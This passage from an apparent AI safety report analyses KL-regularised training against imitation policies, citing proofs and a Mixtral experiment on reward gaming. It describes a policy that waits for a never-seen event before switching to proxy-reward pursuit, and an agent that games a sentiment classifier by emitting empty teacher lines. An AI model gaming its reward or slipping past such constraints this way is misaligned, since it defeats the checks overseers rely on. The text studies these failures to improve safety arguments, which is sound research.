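Better prediction doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because a careful predictor stays uncertain in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues prove this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each hypothesis about how a person behaves, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event first occurs, then predicts behaviour that serves a different goal. If the change adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the second hypothesis has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. Until the event occurs, no data can distinguish the two.

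A policy can therefore wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then pursue the proxy reward almost optimally. Its KL divergence from the imitator is limited mainly by the number of bits needed to describe the event and the goal. Twenty extra bits correspond to about 14 nats over the policy's entire future behaviour. More training data makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

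This is possible because the imitator leaves some probability for unlikely behaviour, so the reference's broad support hurts safety. However, the theorem is about an idealised predictor that nobody can build, and it assumes that policies near-optimal for the proxy are dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the base model wrote the student's, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive replies. With a KL limit of 20 nats for a 256-token episode, the agent learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. The base model then tended to leave the student's lines empty too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent used most of the allowed KL divergence on its first few empty lines. After that, the base model predicted more empty lines, so continuing added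 very little to the KL divergence.

GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teaching better in 88.7% of comparisons with 20-nat agents and 84.7% of comparisons with 10-nat agents. In longer episodes with the same total KL budget, empty replies were at least as frequent as in shorter ones, even though the KL per token was lower. A small KL per token is therefore poor evidence that a long conversation will look normal.

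A KL limit of 10 nats lets an agent always behave in a way that the base policy does once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. Their guess is plausible, but they didn't measure the frequency. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour with only a small KL divergence. They acknowledge that it doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are simple.

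Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would make the problem worse. A finite KL limit prevents the policy from taking any action that has zero probability under the reference policy. A total variation limit of 0.01 would let the policy move 1% of its probability to the action with the highest proxy value, even if the reference policy perfectly imitated a person who never took that action.

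Cohen and colleagues' remedy creates more of those zeros. A pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives actions A, B and X probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so a limit on KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person.

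*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which introduced this imitator, proves that events that are extremely unlikely when the person acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts. The imitator's requests for help also become rare over time. But there is no practical way to compute the imitator, and an ordinary softmax model can't give any action a probability of exactly zero.

### When harmful outputs must be impossible

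Some safety arguments would be simplest if harmful outputs had zero probability, but concentrating a softmax policy can't reduce any output's probability to zero. Suppose response D is harmful and the near-deterministic policy gives it once in 1.1 million responses. Doubling the sampling temperature replaces every ratio between probabilities with its square root, so D then appears about once in 1,060 responses. Impossibility results about prompting use similar reasoning to show that, under further assumptions, for any behaviour with positive probability, some prompt can make it likely.

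Finding no failures in testing doesn't prove that failures are impossible either. The $3/n$ rule for problems that a model never solves also applies to harmful failures, so after 3,000 samples without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were that high, a service that answers a million requests a day would produce about 1,000 failures daily. Someone who could send the same request 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of causing at least one failure if each attempt had that failure rate.

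This bound doesn't depend on the policy's support or entropy, but it does require independent samples from the conditions of actual use. If a model is nearly deterministic and testers draw 100 responses to each of 30 randomly chosen prompts, they have 3,000 responses but only about 30 independent observations, and the bound on the failure rate across prompts is 9.5%. Testing 3,000 different prompts once each would give the bound of 1 in 1,000 again. A change in prompts, temperature or model weights requires a new test.

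A safety argument that tolerates a small risk does not require any policy or output to have zero probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) takes this approach for a predictive model that works behind a separate safety check. It counts a predictor as dangerous only if deploying it would cause harm with a probability above a chosen threshold. This definition is compatible with full support, but showing by sampling alone that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million samples without a failure. If that model were then used as the base for a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$, the guaranteed limit on the failure rate would rise to 1 in 1,000.
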